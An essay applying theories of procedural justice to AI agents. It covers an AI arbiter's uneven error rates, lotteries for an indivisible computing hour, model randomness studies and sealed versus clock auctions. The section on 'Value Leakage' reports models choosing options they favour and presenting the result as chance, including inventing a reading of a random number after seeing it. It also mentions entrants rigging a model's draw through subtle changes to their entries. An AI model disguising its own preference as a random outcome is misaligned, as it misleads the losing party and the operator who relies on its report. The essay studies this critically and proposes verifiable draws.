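In all these cases, whether a guarantee is possible, and therefore which kind of procedural justice applies, depends on the fairness criterion. Weakening the criterion enlarges F, the set of fair outcomes. This preserves any existing guarantee and can create a new one. For example, dividing three slots without envy may be impossible, but dividing them so that the result is envy-free up to one good is a case of perfect procedural justice.

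We cannot make just any procedure perfect by lowering our standards. Aziz observes that giving everyone nothing is envy-free, and a court that acquits everybody never convicts an innocent person. Both guarantees hold, but they omit something that the participants or the public have a claim to. EF1 also does little to help two agents that want the same indivisible hour, because giving it to either one satisfies the criterion. An operator could give the hour to the same agent every day and satisfy EF1 each time. Choosing which agent gets the hour still requires a fair procedure, such as drawing lots.

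People may also care about a different criterion from the one a procedure guarantees. Dupuis-Roy and Gosselin had 39 pairs of students divide six $10 gift certificates using seven procedures, including four sophisticated ones that in theory guarantee envy-freeness and efficiency. But the students rated the results of strict alternation fairest on average. In strict alternation, a randomly chosen student picks first and the two then take turns. In a regression, equal numbers of certificates predicted perceived fairness, but envy-freeness did not.

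The experiment is small, and people are likely to count certificates that have the same face value, so it is weak evidence about how they would judge the division of a house or a week of computing. Dupuis-Roy and Gosselin class strict alternation as an imperfect procedure with no guarantee of fairness, but it is round-robin with two participants, so it does guarantee fairness by the standard of envy-freeness up to one item (EF1).

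### The cake and the courtroom

Some philosophers doubt that the line between perfect and imperfect procedural justice falls where Rawls put it. Poama cites Martin Gustafsson's article *On Rawls's Distinction between Perfect and Imperfect Procedural Justice* (2004) as opposed to the view that criminal justice is imperfect. One can also argue, without any theory of criminal justice, that Rawls's two examples, cutting a cake and holding a trial, differ only in how much he idealised them. He gives the cake cutter a steady hand and a clear view of what everyone wants, but leaves the trial with the ordinary problems of missing evidence and mistaken witnesses. Cutting the cake is fallible too if the knife can slip, and the court always gets the verdict right if every witness is honest and the evidence is complete.

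The challenge succeeds against any attempt to sort whole activities into kinds of procedural justice. A court that decides whether a car overstayed at a parking meter may have a perfectly reliable record, and an agent dividing a cake may know little about what its principal likes. The label applies to a particular description of a problem, which includes a criterion and assumptions about what the participants know and can do.

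But idealising the trial takes a stronger assumption than idealising cut-and-choose. In cut-and-choose, each agent needs only to know its own values and act on them to secure half, whatever the other agent does. An innocent defendant can tell the truth and follow every rule, and the court may still convict them, because it needs to know a fact that the defendant may be unable to prove. To make the trial perfect, we have to assume that the court can always find out what happened, which is the problem the trial is meant to solve.

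Small mistakes also do less damage in cut-and-choose than in a trial. If the cutter misjudges and divides the cake 51 to 49 by its own values, it still gets at least 49. Cut-and-choose therefore still guarantees a fair outcome if we relax the criterion by the size of the mistake. A trial has no similar guarantee, because a small mistake about the evidence can be enough to convict an innocent person.

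## When should the result of a fallible procedure stand?

Suppose an online marketplace uses an AI arbiter to settle disputes between buyers' agents and sellers' agents. A buyer's agent complains that a $400 camera is not the model its principal ordered. Both agents submit their records, and the arbiter follows every rule but orders a refund even though the camera was the right model.

In imperfect procedural justice, even the best available procedure will sometimes wrongly rule against someone. When it rules against a seller, we therefore have to ask separately whether the ruling is correct, whether it binds the seller, and whether the seller should be able to appeal.

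The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the example of an umpire to explain how a ruling can be final but wrong. As *Final But Not Infallible* (1998) recounts it, the players cannot challenge the umpire's score, but the umpire still has a duty to apply the scoring rule as well as possible.

A ruling that is open to appeal can also bind people once the appeal has failed. In *On Following Orders in an Unjust War* (2007), David Estlund imagines a jailer who watched a trial on television and knows that an honest jury convicted an innocent man. The jailer could let him escape without anyone realising it was intentional. Estlund thinks the jailer may first contest the verdict, but should keep the man in jail if it stands.

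In *Procedural justice*, Lawrence Solum points out that a perfectly accurate legal system would be monstrously unfair if every dispute took up the parties' whole lives. Appeals therefore have to end at some point, and some errors will remain. Solum says the hard question of procedural justice is why a loser who knows that a ruling is wrong should still regard it as binding.

### Better than random

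One answer is that the loser has to obey a ruling only if it is correct. Estlund, in *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation* (1997), calls this a correctness theory and rejects it. Conscientious people disagree about which decisions are correct, so on this theory they would also disagree about which ones to obey. In the marketplace, most losers probably think they were right, so a rule that bound them only to correct rulings would settle very few disputes.

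Fairness alone doesn't answer the question either. A coin toss between the buyer and the seller would be fair, but it would give the seller little reason to pay for a camera that was the right model. Estlund also imagines citizens voting on who goes to prison, based on whom they would like to see there. The vote is fair because everyone, including the defendant, has one vote. But it doesn't justify the jailer in locking anyone up, because nobody has tried to find out who is guilty.

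Estlund's own view, set out in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009), combines fairness with some accuracy. He argues that democratic decisions can be legitimate and binding even when mistaken. The procedure must do better than random at finding the right answer, and it must be the most accurate of the procedures that people can generally accept. Unreasonable objections, such as those of people who want to subordinate everyone else, don't make a procedure unacceptable. But a procedure that hands decisions to an expert is unacceptable if others can reasonably doubt that person's expertise.

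Estlund's model is the jury. Cross-examination and deliberation give a jury some ability to convict only the guilty, and he thinks this is part of why even its wrong verdicts bind people. If only correct verdicts were binding, jailers could release prisoners they believed innocent, and vigilantes could punish people they believed guilty. Few people have consented to a court's authority, but Estlund argues that refusing consent to a decent jury system would be wrong, and that a wrongful refusal leaves people as bound as if they had agreed.

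A procedure's authority has limits. No trial, however careful, could oblige a jailer to torture someone. In *The Weight of Authority in War*, Estlund (2025) adds that authority can lapse if obeying would contribute to something terrible enough. He also restricts his defence of obedience to cases where the authority has done all that anyone could expect to avoid a mistake and has already considered any relevant evidence the person under orders has.

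An agent that carries out the marketplace's refunds is in much the same position as the jailer. If it has a delivery photograph that the arbiter never saw, the condition about evidence is not met, and the agent should send the photograph to the arbiter before it pays. If the arbiter considered the photograph and still ruled for the buyer, Estlund's argument suggests that the agent should pay. Renzo (2025) raises a harder case, in which the victims of a mistaken order are not subject to the authority that gave it. The seller joined the marketplace and accepted its arbiter, but that would not justify an order to delete a stranger's files.

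### The barista's coin

In *The Limits of Instrumental Proceduralism*, Monaghan (2022) argues that "better than random" is much too low a standard. He compares legitimate decisions with justified beliefs. An expert and a novice might both identify a bird correctly, but only the expert's belief is justified, because only the expert can reliably tell birds apart.

Suppose a barista tosses a coin to decide whether each customer wants a latte or a cappuccino. If it lands tails, he believes the customer wants a latte. Unknown to him, every customer wants a latte, and the coin lands tails 50.01% of the time. He is right slightly more often than not, but his beliefs have almost no justification.

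Monaghan compares legitimacy to justification and to knowledge. If legitimacy comes in degrees, as justification does, a barely reliable procedure gives its results so little legitimacy that even a weak reason to disobey could outweigh it. Such a procedure gives its results no legitimacy at all if legitimacy has a threshold, as knowledge does. A court that decided guilt with a coin that was right 50.01% of the time would do better than chance, but hardly anyone would accept its verdicts.

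The court example is convincing, but it addresses only part of Estlund's standard. A jury is more accurate than a coin and people can generally accept it, so Estlund would reject the coin too. Similarly, the barista should ask his customers. Monaghan's argument matters most when no available procedure is much better than the coin.

Besides its low success rate, another fault of the coin is that its result doesn't depend on what the customer wants, so if everyone wanted a cappuccino, the barista would be right 49.99% of the time. A procedure can have this fault and still be highly accurate. If 95% of complaints in the marketplace were justified, an arbiter that always ruled for the buyer would be right 95% of the time, but it would rule against every seller who had done nothing wrong.

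People might need a binding decision even from a poor procedure. If two agents each believe that a shared file is theirs to edit, and they keep overwriting each other's work, almost any ruling would be better than none. Monaghan replies that this argument replaces the procedural justification with a consequentialist one, because the agents would be complying for the sake of the results and not because of how the decision was made.

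He is right, and the difference matters in practice. The need to settle a dispute gives people a reason to comply only while compliance helps to settle it. It would give the seller no reason to pay if keeping the $400 would cause no further trouble. Nor is it a reason to keep a poor procedure when a better one is available. But the objection shows that an unreliable ruling can be worth following, and the two agents should not go back to overwriting each other's work just because their arbiter fell short of Monaghan's standard.

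### Predictable and uneven errors

Monaghan's other two conditions apply even to procedures that are reliable overall. One is that the error must not be a predictable failure, whether or not anyone has predicted it. The Mercator map of the world is a good guide to whether Germany is larger than Belgium, but it enlarges land far from the equator, so Greenland looks about as big as Africa. A person who trusts the map about Greenland has little or no justification for doing so, even if they have never heard of the distortion.

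In court, such failures can come from a bribed judge, an incompetent lawyer or racial bias. Monaghan cites a study of more than 77,000 sentences, which averaged 64 months for Black offenders and 32 for white offenders. The study attributed over half of the variance to ethnicity, but another study he cites found that the seriousness of the offence explained most of the variation in sentence length.

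The remaining condition is that errors fall fairly evenly across the population. If a court is right 90% of the time but nearly all its mistakes concern one minority, members of that minority can ask why they should obey its rulings, since being usually right about other people gives them no reason to.

Suppose the marketplace audits 1,000 of its arbiter's rulings and sorts them by the language of the seller's records.

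| Seller's records | Disputes | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 900 | 855 | 45 | 95% |
| Swahili | 100 | 45 | 55 | 45% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 90% |

Each dispute has two possible outcomes, so a coin would be right about half the time, and the arbiter easily passes the better-than-random test overall. It fails Estlund's other requirement if people would accept a more accurate procedure. For example, tossing a coin for the Swahili disputes would raise the expected number of correct rulings from 900 to 905. A human reviewer who reads Swahili would be a more sensible choice and should do better still.

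The audit is weak evidence that the arbiter is less accurate than a coin flip on Swahili records, since a fair coin would get 45 or fewer right out of 100 about 18% of the time. But it leaves no real doubt that the arbiter is much less accurate on Swahili records than on English ones.

Monaghan gives no figure for "highly reliable", and whether 90% qualifies depends on the stakes. It might be enough for deciding refunds, but a court that was wrong about one defendant in ten would be alarming.

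The Swahili rulings are predictable failures, because the marketplace can see the language of the records before the arbiter rules. Monaghan's argument seems to undermine even the 45 correct Swahili rulings, since a ruling that is right by luck resembles a belief that is true by luck. The winners of those rulings may still deserve the money, but they would have to show it from the facts rather than from the arbiter's decision. The 45 mistakes in English appear to be honest ones, unless closer study finds a pattern in them too.

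The arbiter also fails the test of even distribution. Swahili disputes are a tenth of the total but contain 55 of the 100 errors, and a ruling is 11 times as likely to be wrong in Swahili as in English. The table does not show who lost from these errors. The sellers are the ones with reason to object if all 55 went against them, but if the errors were evenly split, the buyers who deal with them have just as much reason.

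Spreading the errors evenly would not necessarily be an improvement. An arbiter that was wrong 10% of the time in both languages would still make 100 mistakes, and its mistakes in English would double to 90. It would be better to keep the arbiter for English disputes and send the Swahili ones elsewhere. If the marketplace can review only 100 past rulings, it will find 55 errors by reviewing the Swahili ones and about five by reviewing 100 English ones chosen at random.

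Monaghan's reply to a similar objection, about courts that treat Black and white defendants differently, suggests that we can't make a test of reliability sufficient by splitting the marketplace into two procedures, one reliable and one unreliable. If every difference in reliability created a new procedure, he argues, each ruling would end up as its own procedure, either perfectly right or perfectly wrong. We would then be back to the theory that only correct rulings are legitimate.

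We can avoid that result by grouping disputes only by features known before the ruling, such as language. Even then, anyone who tries enough groups will find one with a high error rate by chance. Suppose an arbiter is 90% accurate on every kind of dispute. If an evaluator sorted 1,000 of its rulings into 50 groups of 20, about two groups would contain five or more errors. An evaluator should therefore choose the groups in advance, or check a suspicious one against new cases.

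### A chance to be heard

Losers can object that a procedure is less accurate in cases like theirs, as a seller with Swahili records could, so accuracy across all disputes isn't enough to answer Solum's hard question. Solum answers that final rulings bind people only if they had a right to take part, meaning notice of the case and an equal and meaningful opportunity to present evidence and arguments. Someone who chooses not to use that opportunity can't complain later that nobody heard them.

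Solum tests this idea by imagining a secret criminal court that never makes a mistake but excludes the defendant. He thinks the people it convicts still suffer an injustice, even though they know they are guilty. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow suspects that complaints about not being heard are really complaints about the result. He asks whether people would value a hearing if they knew it could not affect the decision. Solum replies that such a hearing would not be participation, because participation has to be able to affect the result. But he denies that the only value of participation is to make the result more accurate.

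The secret court is a persuasive example when the penalty is prison, but less so for small disputes with a reliable record. Professional tennis tournaments use cameras to decide whether a ball was out, and few people think this wrongs the players, who have no say in the calls, though they agreed to the system by entering the tournament. A seller joining a marketplace might also agree to let the arbiter decide small disputes from the delivery logs alone. That would fit Solum's view, since people can waive the right to take part, but only if the seller understood the terms and had a real choice.

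Hearing an agent can count as hearing the seller if the seller chose the agent and can instruct it, as a client does a lawyer. An agent that the marketplace assigns is more like the guardian in an example of Solum's. A creditor sues a competent adult over a debt, and the court refuses to let the defendant participate and appoints a guardian instead. The guardian handles the case well but loses because of a mistake. Solum thinks the defendant has good reason to deny that the judgment is legitimate, and a seller with an assigned agent is in a similar position even if the agent argues well.

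The legal scholar Owen Fiss argued that it is enough for someone to represent a person's interests adequately. Solum objects that individuals define their own interests and speak for themselves. The seller's agent, for example, might accept the refund order because $400 is not worth an appeal, even though the seller cares much more about a public record that they sent the wrong camera.

Solum's principles allow a representative to stand in when direct participation is impracticable, if the person represented has a practicable opportunity to challenge the representation. Suppose the seller gave the agent a photograph of the camera and the agent failed to submit it, so the evidence was left out without the seller choosing to omit it. Monaghan notes that courts can overturn a conviction if the defendant shows that an incompetent lawyer caused it. A marketplace could reopen a ruling on the same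 grounds. A personal hearing would cost more than a $4 dispute is worth, so agents could handle disputes of that size alone, but the seller would still need to learn of the ruling and be able to challenge how the agent handled the case.

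## Is a lottery fair whatever it draws?

When a lab's agent and a company's agent have equal claims to an hour of computing time that they can't split, there is no right winner that a coin toss could fail to pick. This makes the lottery the strongest candidate for pure procedural justice, but only if the claims are equal and the coin is fair.

### Diamond's coin

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond used a lottery between two people to attack an argument for utilitarianism. John Harsanyi had derived utilitarianism from three axioms, as Piller, in *Treating Broome Fairly*, recounts. One axiom required a society to rank its options by their expected value, as a rational individual would. Let A be the outcome in which Ann gets some indivisible good, and B the outcome in which Bob gets it. If the two are equally valuable, with W(A) = W(B) = 1, then the value of tossing a fair coin between them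 is

½·W(A) + ½·W(B) = 1

So under Harsanyi's axioms, tossing the coin is no better than giving the good to Ann. Diamond thought this conflicted with what people feel about fairness. Either way, one person gets the good and the other gets nothing, but the toss seems fairer because it gives Bob a chance.

A defender of Harsanyi can say that "Ann gets it after a fair toss" and "Ann gets it because someone picked her" are different outcomes, and that the first is more valuable. This preserves the axiom, but only by granting that an outcome's value depends on how it came about, much as Rawls says of gambling. A stronger defence is that the toss has no value in itself and is useful only for preventing favouritism. That explains why we want a coin when the person choosing might be biased, but not why Bob could still object if an unbiased person picked Ann for no reason when tossing a coin would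 have been just as easy.

### What the loser is owed

The philosopher John Broome has an influential explanation of why the toss is fairer. He defines a claim as a reason to give someone a good, where that reason is a duty owed to the person. Claims can come from needs, property rights or debts of gratitude, among other things. For Broome, fairness means satisfying claims in proportion to their strength, so equal claims require equal satisfaction. The amount doesn't matter, so, as Piller explains, two people with equal claims are treated perfectly fairly even if neither gets anything.

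On Broome's theory, if Ann and Bob have equal claims to something that only one of them can have, the perfectly fair option is to withhold it from both. A lottery is second best because it gives them equal chances but is certain to leave them with unequal results. It is still fairer than handing the good to Ann, which gives them neither equal chances nor equal results, and that is how Broome explains Diamond's example. We should often hold the lottery anyway, because wasting the good would help nobody. Piller imagines a parent who offers to draw lots between two children's plans for Sunday afternoon. The children refuse, because each would rather miss the outing than see the other win. On Broome's theory they have a valid point about fairness, even if missing the outing is a poor choice.

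If Broome is right, a lottery between equal claims is not pure procedural justice, because there is an independent criterion, equal satisfaction, and every possible outcome violates it. Whether he is right seems to depend on what the claims are to. Piller raises this question about scarce medical treatment. If people have a claim to a reasonably long life, the young have a stronger claim to treatment than the old, but if ill people only have a claim to medical attention, age makes no difference. Similarly, losing the toss leaves Bob's claim unsatisfied if he has a claim to the good itself, but not if he only has a claim to an equal chance. A claim to an equal chance fits the computing hour better, provided the operator never promised that hour to anyone. A patient who needs a kidney more plausibly has a claim to the kidney itself.

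### Unequal claims

If only the lab has booked the hour, the lab should get it and there is no reason to toss a coin. The case is harder when both have a claim but one claim is stronger. Suppose the lab and the company bought the machine together and the lab paid two thirds of the price. Broome recommends a weighted lottery, in which each candidate's chance is proportional to the strength of its claim. The lab would have a 2/3 chance of getting the hour and the company 1/3. An equal lottery would be unfair to the lab, because it would treat unequal claims as equal.

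Broome thinks the company should get some chance even though its claim is weaker, because the two claims are owed to different people and the stronger does not simply outweigh the weaker. The lab's larger payment doesn't cancel what the operator owes the company. Broome also holds, as a requirement separate from fairness, that claims ought to be satisfied. If the claims have strengths 2 and 1, giving the hour to the lab satisfies a claim of strength 2, while the weighted lottery satisfies 5/3 on average and the equal lottery 3/2. The weighted lottery therefore gives up some satisfaction for fairness, and it isn't obvious that the operator should always choose it.

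Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, argues that a fair lottery can still be the wrong way to decide. If you can save either five people or one, he says that tossing a coin is the only fair procedure, but that you should save the five without tossing it, because the greater good overrides fairness.

The weights are also hard to set. Two payments are easy to compare, but it is difficult to tell whether one patient's need is twice or three times as strong as another's, and so whether the needier patient's chance should be 2/3 or 3/4. If the strengths are known, a computer can produce exactly the right chances. The weighted lottery is then sure to meet Broome's criterion ex ante, but it will violate the criterion ex post because one agent gets the whole hour.

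### Is a chance a share?

Critics of Broome can object that a chance of a good is not a share of it. If the company has a 1/3 chance in a draw and loses, it doesn't get a third of an hour or run a third of its tests. It is in the same position as if the operator had given the hour to the lab without a draw. The critics can therefore ask how the draw has done anything to satisfy the company's claim.

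Broome can reply that a chance is only a substitute for a share, for use when the good is indivisible, and he already accepts that it is an inferior substitute. Chances also matter to the people who hold them. If the operator secretly cut the company's chance from 1/3 to zero, that would wrong the company, even if it would have lost anyway. This reply seems right, but it doesn't show that a chance partly satisfies a claim to the good itself.

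The objection is much stronger when real shares are possible. Suppose the lab and the company both want the same hour every day for 90 days. Weighted draws would give the lab 60 of those hours on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.5, so the lab could easily get 55 or 65. A rota that gives the lab two days in every three would give it exactly 60. The operator should use the rota, because it guarantees the proportional shares that the draws give only on average, and keep lotteries for goods that come up once.

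### When a language model makes the draw

An operator that already uses a language model to manage the queue might ask it to pick an agent at random. The model computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, and software then draws one at random. But those probabilities come from the model's training and may not match the ones the operator asked for.

In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to simulate a fair coin toss without reasoning first, 50 times in each of four languages. The table gives the share of each model's tosses that landed on its more common side.

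| Model | English | Chinese | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 84% | 54% | 96% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 70% | 100% | 60% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 96% | 90% | 98% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 94% | 96% | 70% | 78% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 66% | 52% | 64% | 72% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64% | 98% | 66% | 78% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 68% | 74% | 54% | 72% |

With a fair coin, one side would reach 66% in only about 3% of such runs, or about one of the 28 entries, but 21 entries are that high. Changing the language can reverse the bias. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always answered tails in English, Chinese and Spanish, but usually heads in French. An agent assigned tails would almost certainly win if the operator wrote in English, but would probably lose if the operator wrote in French.

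Small details of the entries can affect the draw too. In another test, the models had to choose at random among four pictures of the same rose, one with a blur too slight for a casual viewer to notice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the blurred rose 44 times out of 50 in English. An entrant that could change how its entry looked might be able to rig such a draw.

The operator could cancel the bias by randomly deciding which agent gets heads. Even a coin that always lands tails is fair if a fair draw decided who has tails. But then the earlier draw is what makes the result fair, and the model's coin flip adds nothing.

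In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, for 1,000 random numbers from each of 15 probability distributions. They used statistical tests that a perfect source would pass about 99% of the time. When they requested each number separately, ten models failed on all 15 distributions and the other passed on one. Models did a little better when they wrote all 1,000 numbers in a single reply, where they could adjust later numbers to earlier ones, but the median model still passed on only 7% of the distributions.

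In another test, which resembles a lottery with four entrants, six of the models wrote multiple-choice questions and had to place the correct answer at random among four positions. GPT-OSS-120B put it in the third position 54.6% of the time and in the first only 4.5% of the time.

Newer models have the same problem. In November 2026, Foster told six models to choose between two letters with stated probabilities (*Do Language Models Mix?*, 2026). The models were Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. When reasoning was on and the probabilities were unequal, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the likelier letter every time. In the weighted lottery for the computing hour, choosing this way would reduce the company's chance from 1/3 to zero.

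Showing the models their earlier choices made them more balanced but also predictable. When Foster asked Gemma 4 to choose evenly between two letters ten times in a row, all 48 of its sequences contained exactly five of each letter, so anyone who had seen nine choices could name the tenth. A random-number tool worked much better, cutting the models' average error from 15–19 percentage points to 1–3. *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context* (2026) reports that one model explained its failure by writing "I have no random number generator here".

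### Making do without a tool

*Flipping Against All Odds* (Xiao, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) tries to improve the models' own draws. It tested Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4.1-nano, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen 2.5 72B on 101 coins with different biases, using 100 requests for each. When the researchers asked Llama directly for a result, its frequencies were off by about 20 percentage points on average. In their alternative, verbalized rejection sampling, a program tosses a fair coin, and the model sees the result and the target probability and decides whether to accept the toss or ask for another. To get heads 30% of the time, the model should accept every tails and three sevenths of the heads.

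This reduced Llama's average error to about 6 points, and even a perfect source would show about 3 points with so few requests. But it doesn't help with a lottery between equal claims, because the correct rule for a fair coin is to accept every toss. The program then makes the draw, and the model can only make it less fair.

Guo, Lv and colleagues (2026) used no program in *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models*. They first asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax-M2.5, Qwen3.6 Plus and Grok 4.20 for random strings of 16 characters, which could serve as seeds for a draw. Every model favoured some characters over others, and Kimi K2.5 used only 29 of the 95 available.

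Their remedy is to have a model write two strings and compare them character by character. Each pair gives a 1 if the first string's character comes later in the standard computer ordering, and a 0 otherwise. If the model favours the same characters in both strings, and the strings are otherwise independent, the bias cancels out, apart from ties. On the multiple-choice task, Qwen3.5-9B put 64% of correct answers in the third position when asked directly, but between 24% and 26% in each position with this method. Guo and colleagues warn against using it for security or where money is directly at stake, because someone who knows the prompt may be able to predict the strings. For the same reason, it is unsuitable for a lottery over anything valuable.

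### Choosing the winner and calling it chance

A preference for tails is at least unrelated to who deserves to win. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found a worse bias in *Value Leakage*. They asked models to score 100 leisure activities and then, in new conversations, to pick at random between pairs of them for a group of friends. GPT-5.5 tended to pick the activities it had scored highly, with a correlation of 0.82 between an activity's score and how often it won. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) describes a similar pattern with social groups, where models claimed to choose at random but often kept choosing the same group.

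Tools helped GPT-5.5 only if they left it little room for interpretation. A coin-flip tool cut the correlation to 0.14, but a clock that gave the time to the microsecond cut it only to 0.53, because the model often decided how to read the time after seeing it. Claude Opus 4.7 did the same when choosing between climbing a mountain, which it preferred, and a nightclub. In one run it decided that an even number meant the mountain. In another, where that rule would have selected the nightclub, it used a different rule that again selected the mountain.

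Betley and colleagues found that the models mostly presented such picks as random. If a model did this with the computing hour, the loser would think it had lost by luck when the model had chosen against it. The operator therefore needs to set the rule for turning a number into a winner before anyone sees the number.

### A draw that others can check

A pure lottery needs a source of randomness outside the model, a list of entrants fixed before the draw, and a record that others can check. If the list isn't fixed, the operator could add a friend's agent after seeing the number. Without a record, the operator could draw five times and announce the result it liked best, even though each draw was random. The record should include the list, the rule and the time set for the draw. It can show that the operator didn't change the rules or hide a result, but it can't prove that the source was unbiased,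 since that takes many draws.

The agents still have to trust whoever supplies the random number. Two agents that trust neither each other nor the operator can produce one together using a method called commit-and-reveal. The computer scientist Manuel Blum described an early version in 1981, for two people tossing a coin by telephone. Modern versions often use a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Anyone can compute the fingerprint, but it is practically impossible to recover an unguessable text from it or to find two texts with the same fingerprint.

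1. The operator publishes the list of entrants, a number for this draw, the deadlines and the rule. The rule here is that the lab's agent wins if two bits match and the company's agent wins if they differ.
2. Each agent uses a random-number tool to get a secret bit, which is 0 or 1, and a long random string.
3. Each agent publishes the hash of its name, the draw number, its bit and its string. This is its commitment.
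4. Once both commitments are public, each agent reveals its bit and its string.
5. Anyone can recompute the two hashes. If they match the commitments, the bits count and the rule gives the winner.

If the lab's agent reveals 1 and the company's reveals 0, the bits differ and the company gets the hour.

Neither agent can improve its chances by choosing its bit cleverly. Suppose the lab's bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the company's agent, which can't see it, chooses 1 with probability q. The bits match with probability ½·q + ½·(1 − q) = ½, whatever q is. So each agent can guarantee itself an even chance by choosing its bit at random, just as each participant in cut-and-choose can guarantee itself half the cake.

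Without the long string, the other agent could hash both possible values of the bit and see which one matched. A string that a language model made up would be risky too, because a rival might guess it. Including the name stops an agent from copying its rival's commitment and later the rival's reveal, which would make the two bits match every time.

A well-known weakness of the method is that the agent that reveals second learns the result before anyone else and can refuse to reveal if it has lost. If the operator then held one new draw, that agent's chance of winning would rise from 1/2 to 3/4. The usual remedy is to make any agent that misses the deadline forfeit. This removes the incentive to stall, but it also punishes an agent whose connection fails, and anyone able to block an agent's messages could make it lose. A generous deadline and a second way to submit the reveal would reduce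 both risks.

Commit-and-reveal also works for weighted lotteries. To give the lab a 2/3 chance, each agent commits to 0, 1 or 2 instead of a bit, and the operator divides the sum of the two numbers by 3. The lab wins if the remainder is 0 or 1, and the company wins if it is 2. The agents could use the same method to choose one of themselves at random to decide for everyone. The lottery would then distribute influence rather than computing time.

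## Is an auction fair because of its rules or because of who wins?

An operator who tosses a coin for a computing hour assumes that the agents' claims are equal. Often the hour is worth more to one agent than to another, and only the agents know how much. Asking them doesn't help much, because they can exaggerate without penalty. In an auction, an agent that exaggerates may have to pay more than the hour is worth to it.

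The economist William Vickrey analysed the second-price sealed-bid auction in 1961. Each bidder submits one private bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's value, v, is the most it would pay for the good. If the highest bid from anyone else is m, the bidder gains v − m by winning and zero by losing. Its own bid therefore affects whether it wins, but not what it pays if it wins.

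- If m < v, winning is profitable. A bid of v wins, and any other winning bid leads to the same price.
- If m > v, winning would cost more than the good is worth. A bid of v loses, which is the best available result.
- If m = v, the gain is zero either way.

So no bid does better than v, whatever the others bid. Economists call such a bid a dominant strategy, and it makes the auction strategy-proof.

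Suppose three agents value the hour at $30, $20 and $10. If they all bid their values, the first wins at $20 and gains $10. If the first bids $18 to try to pay less, the second wins at $18, and the hour produces $20 of value instead of $30. The second agent gains $2 and the operator receives $2 less, so the agent that underbid bears the entire net loss of $10. A bid of $25 would have done no harm, because it would still have won at $20.

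In a first-price auction, winners pay their own bids, so an agent that bids its full value can't gain. Agents have to bid less, and how much less depends on what they expect the others to bid. For three bidders whose values are equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and some maximum, the equilibrium is to bid two thirds of one's value. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026) tested small reasoning models on first-price auctions. The models often failed to choose the best bid even when they had written down the highest value for it. In one test on eBay auctions, their mistakes cost them 7–17% of what a calculator would have earned.

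### Giving the hour to whoever values it most

One independent criterion is that the hour should go to the agent with the highest value. The second-price auction looks like perfect procedural justice by this criterion. Each agent has a reason to bid its value whatever the others bid, and if they all do, the agent with the highest value wins. The operator doesn't need to know any agent's value in advance.

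But this guarantee is weaker than the one in cut-and-choose, where each agent can secure half the cake however badly the other plays. A truthful bidder can be sure of never paying more than its value, but it can't ensure that the hour goes to the agent that values it most. If the agent with a value of $10 mistakenly bids $35, it takes the hour from an agent that bid truthfully. The right winner is guaranteed only if all the agents bid well enough, so we need to know how well AI agents bid.

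Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, ran auctions among three language-model bidders, each with a private value drawn at random from $0 to $49. They compared sealed bids with an ascending clock auction. In the clock auction, the price rises from zero in 50-cent steps, and at each step the remaining bidders choose whether to stay or leave for good. The last bidder left pays the price at which the last rival dropped out. If everyone plays well, both formats have the same winner and, apart from rounding, the same price. The table gives the average difference between bid and value, in dollars.

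| Model | Sealed bid | Ascending clock |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −3.3 | −0.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −5.3 | −0.3 |

All four models bid too little on average in the sealed auction, and all four came closer to their values in the clock auction. The averages understate the error because overbids cancel underbids. Claude's sealed bids averaged only 50 cents below its value but typically missed it by about $2, and some models' bids were off by $10 or $20.

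The highest-value agent can also still win when bids are too low on average. If the agents with values of $30, $20 and $10 all bid $5 too little, the first still wins, and the operator gets $15 instead of $20. The winner changes only when the agents' errors differ by enough to reverse the order of the top bids. An evaluator therefore has to measure both how often the highest-value agent lost and how far the bids were from the values.

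### Why the clock is easier

The clock auction is *obviously* strategy-proof, a stricter property that the economist Shengwu Li introduced in 2017. It requires that, at any point where an agent could depart from the recommended strategy, the worst result of following it is at least as good as the best result of departing.

Suppose an agent values the item at $30 and the clock shows $12. If the agent leaves now, it gains nothing. If it stays and plans to leave at $30, the worst outcome is also to gain nothing. Once the clock reaches $30, leaving still gains nothing, and staying can only break even or lose money. The agent never has to think about what the others will do.

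The sealed auction fails this test. If the hour is worth $30 to an agent, a bid of $30 might lose and gain nothing, while a bid of $29 might win at a price of $1 and gain $29. A bid of $30 would have gained the same $29 against those rivals, but the agent has to compare the two bids case by case to see this.

Zhu and colleagues chose older models because they still made enough mistakes to study. In an appendix, they report that sealed bids from GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash differed from the models' values by only 3 cents on average, so these models had almost nothing to gain from a simpler format.

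Their accuracy could still depend on wording. One version of the instructions kept the same rule but described the winner's payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids. With that wording, Claude Sonnet 5 went from exactly truthful bids to an average error of $8.70, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's average error rose from 12 cents to $2.24, while the two GPT-5 models were unaffected. In 145 of its plans, Claude Sonnet 5 had mistaken the auction for a first-price auction and correctly worked out the equilibrium bid for that format.

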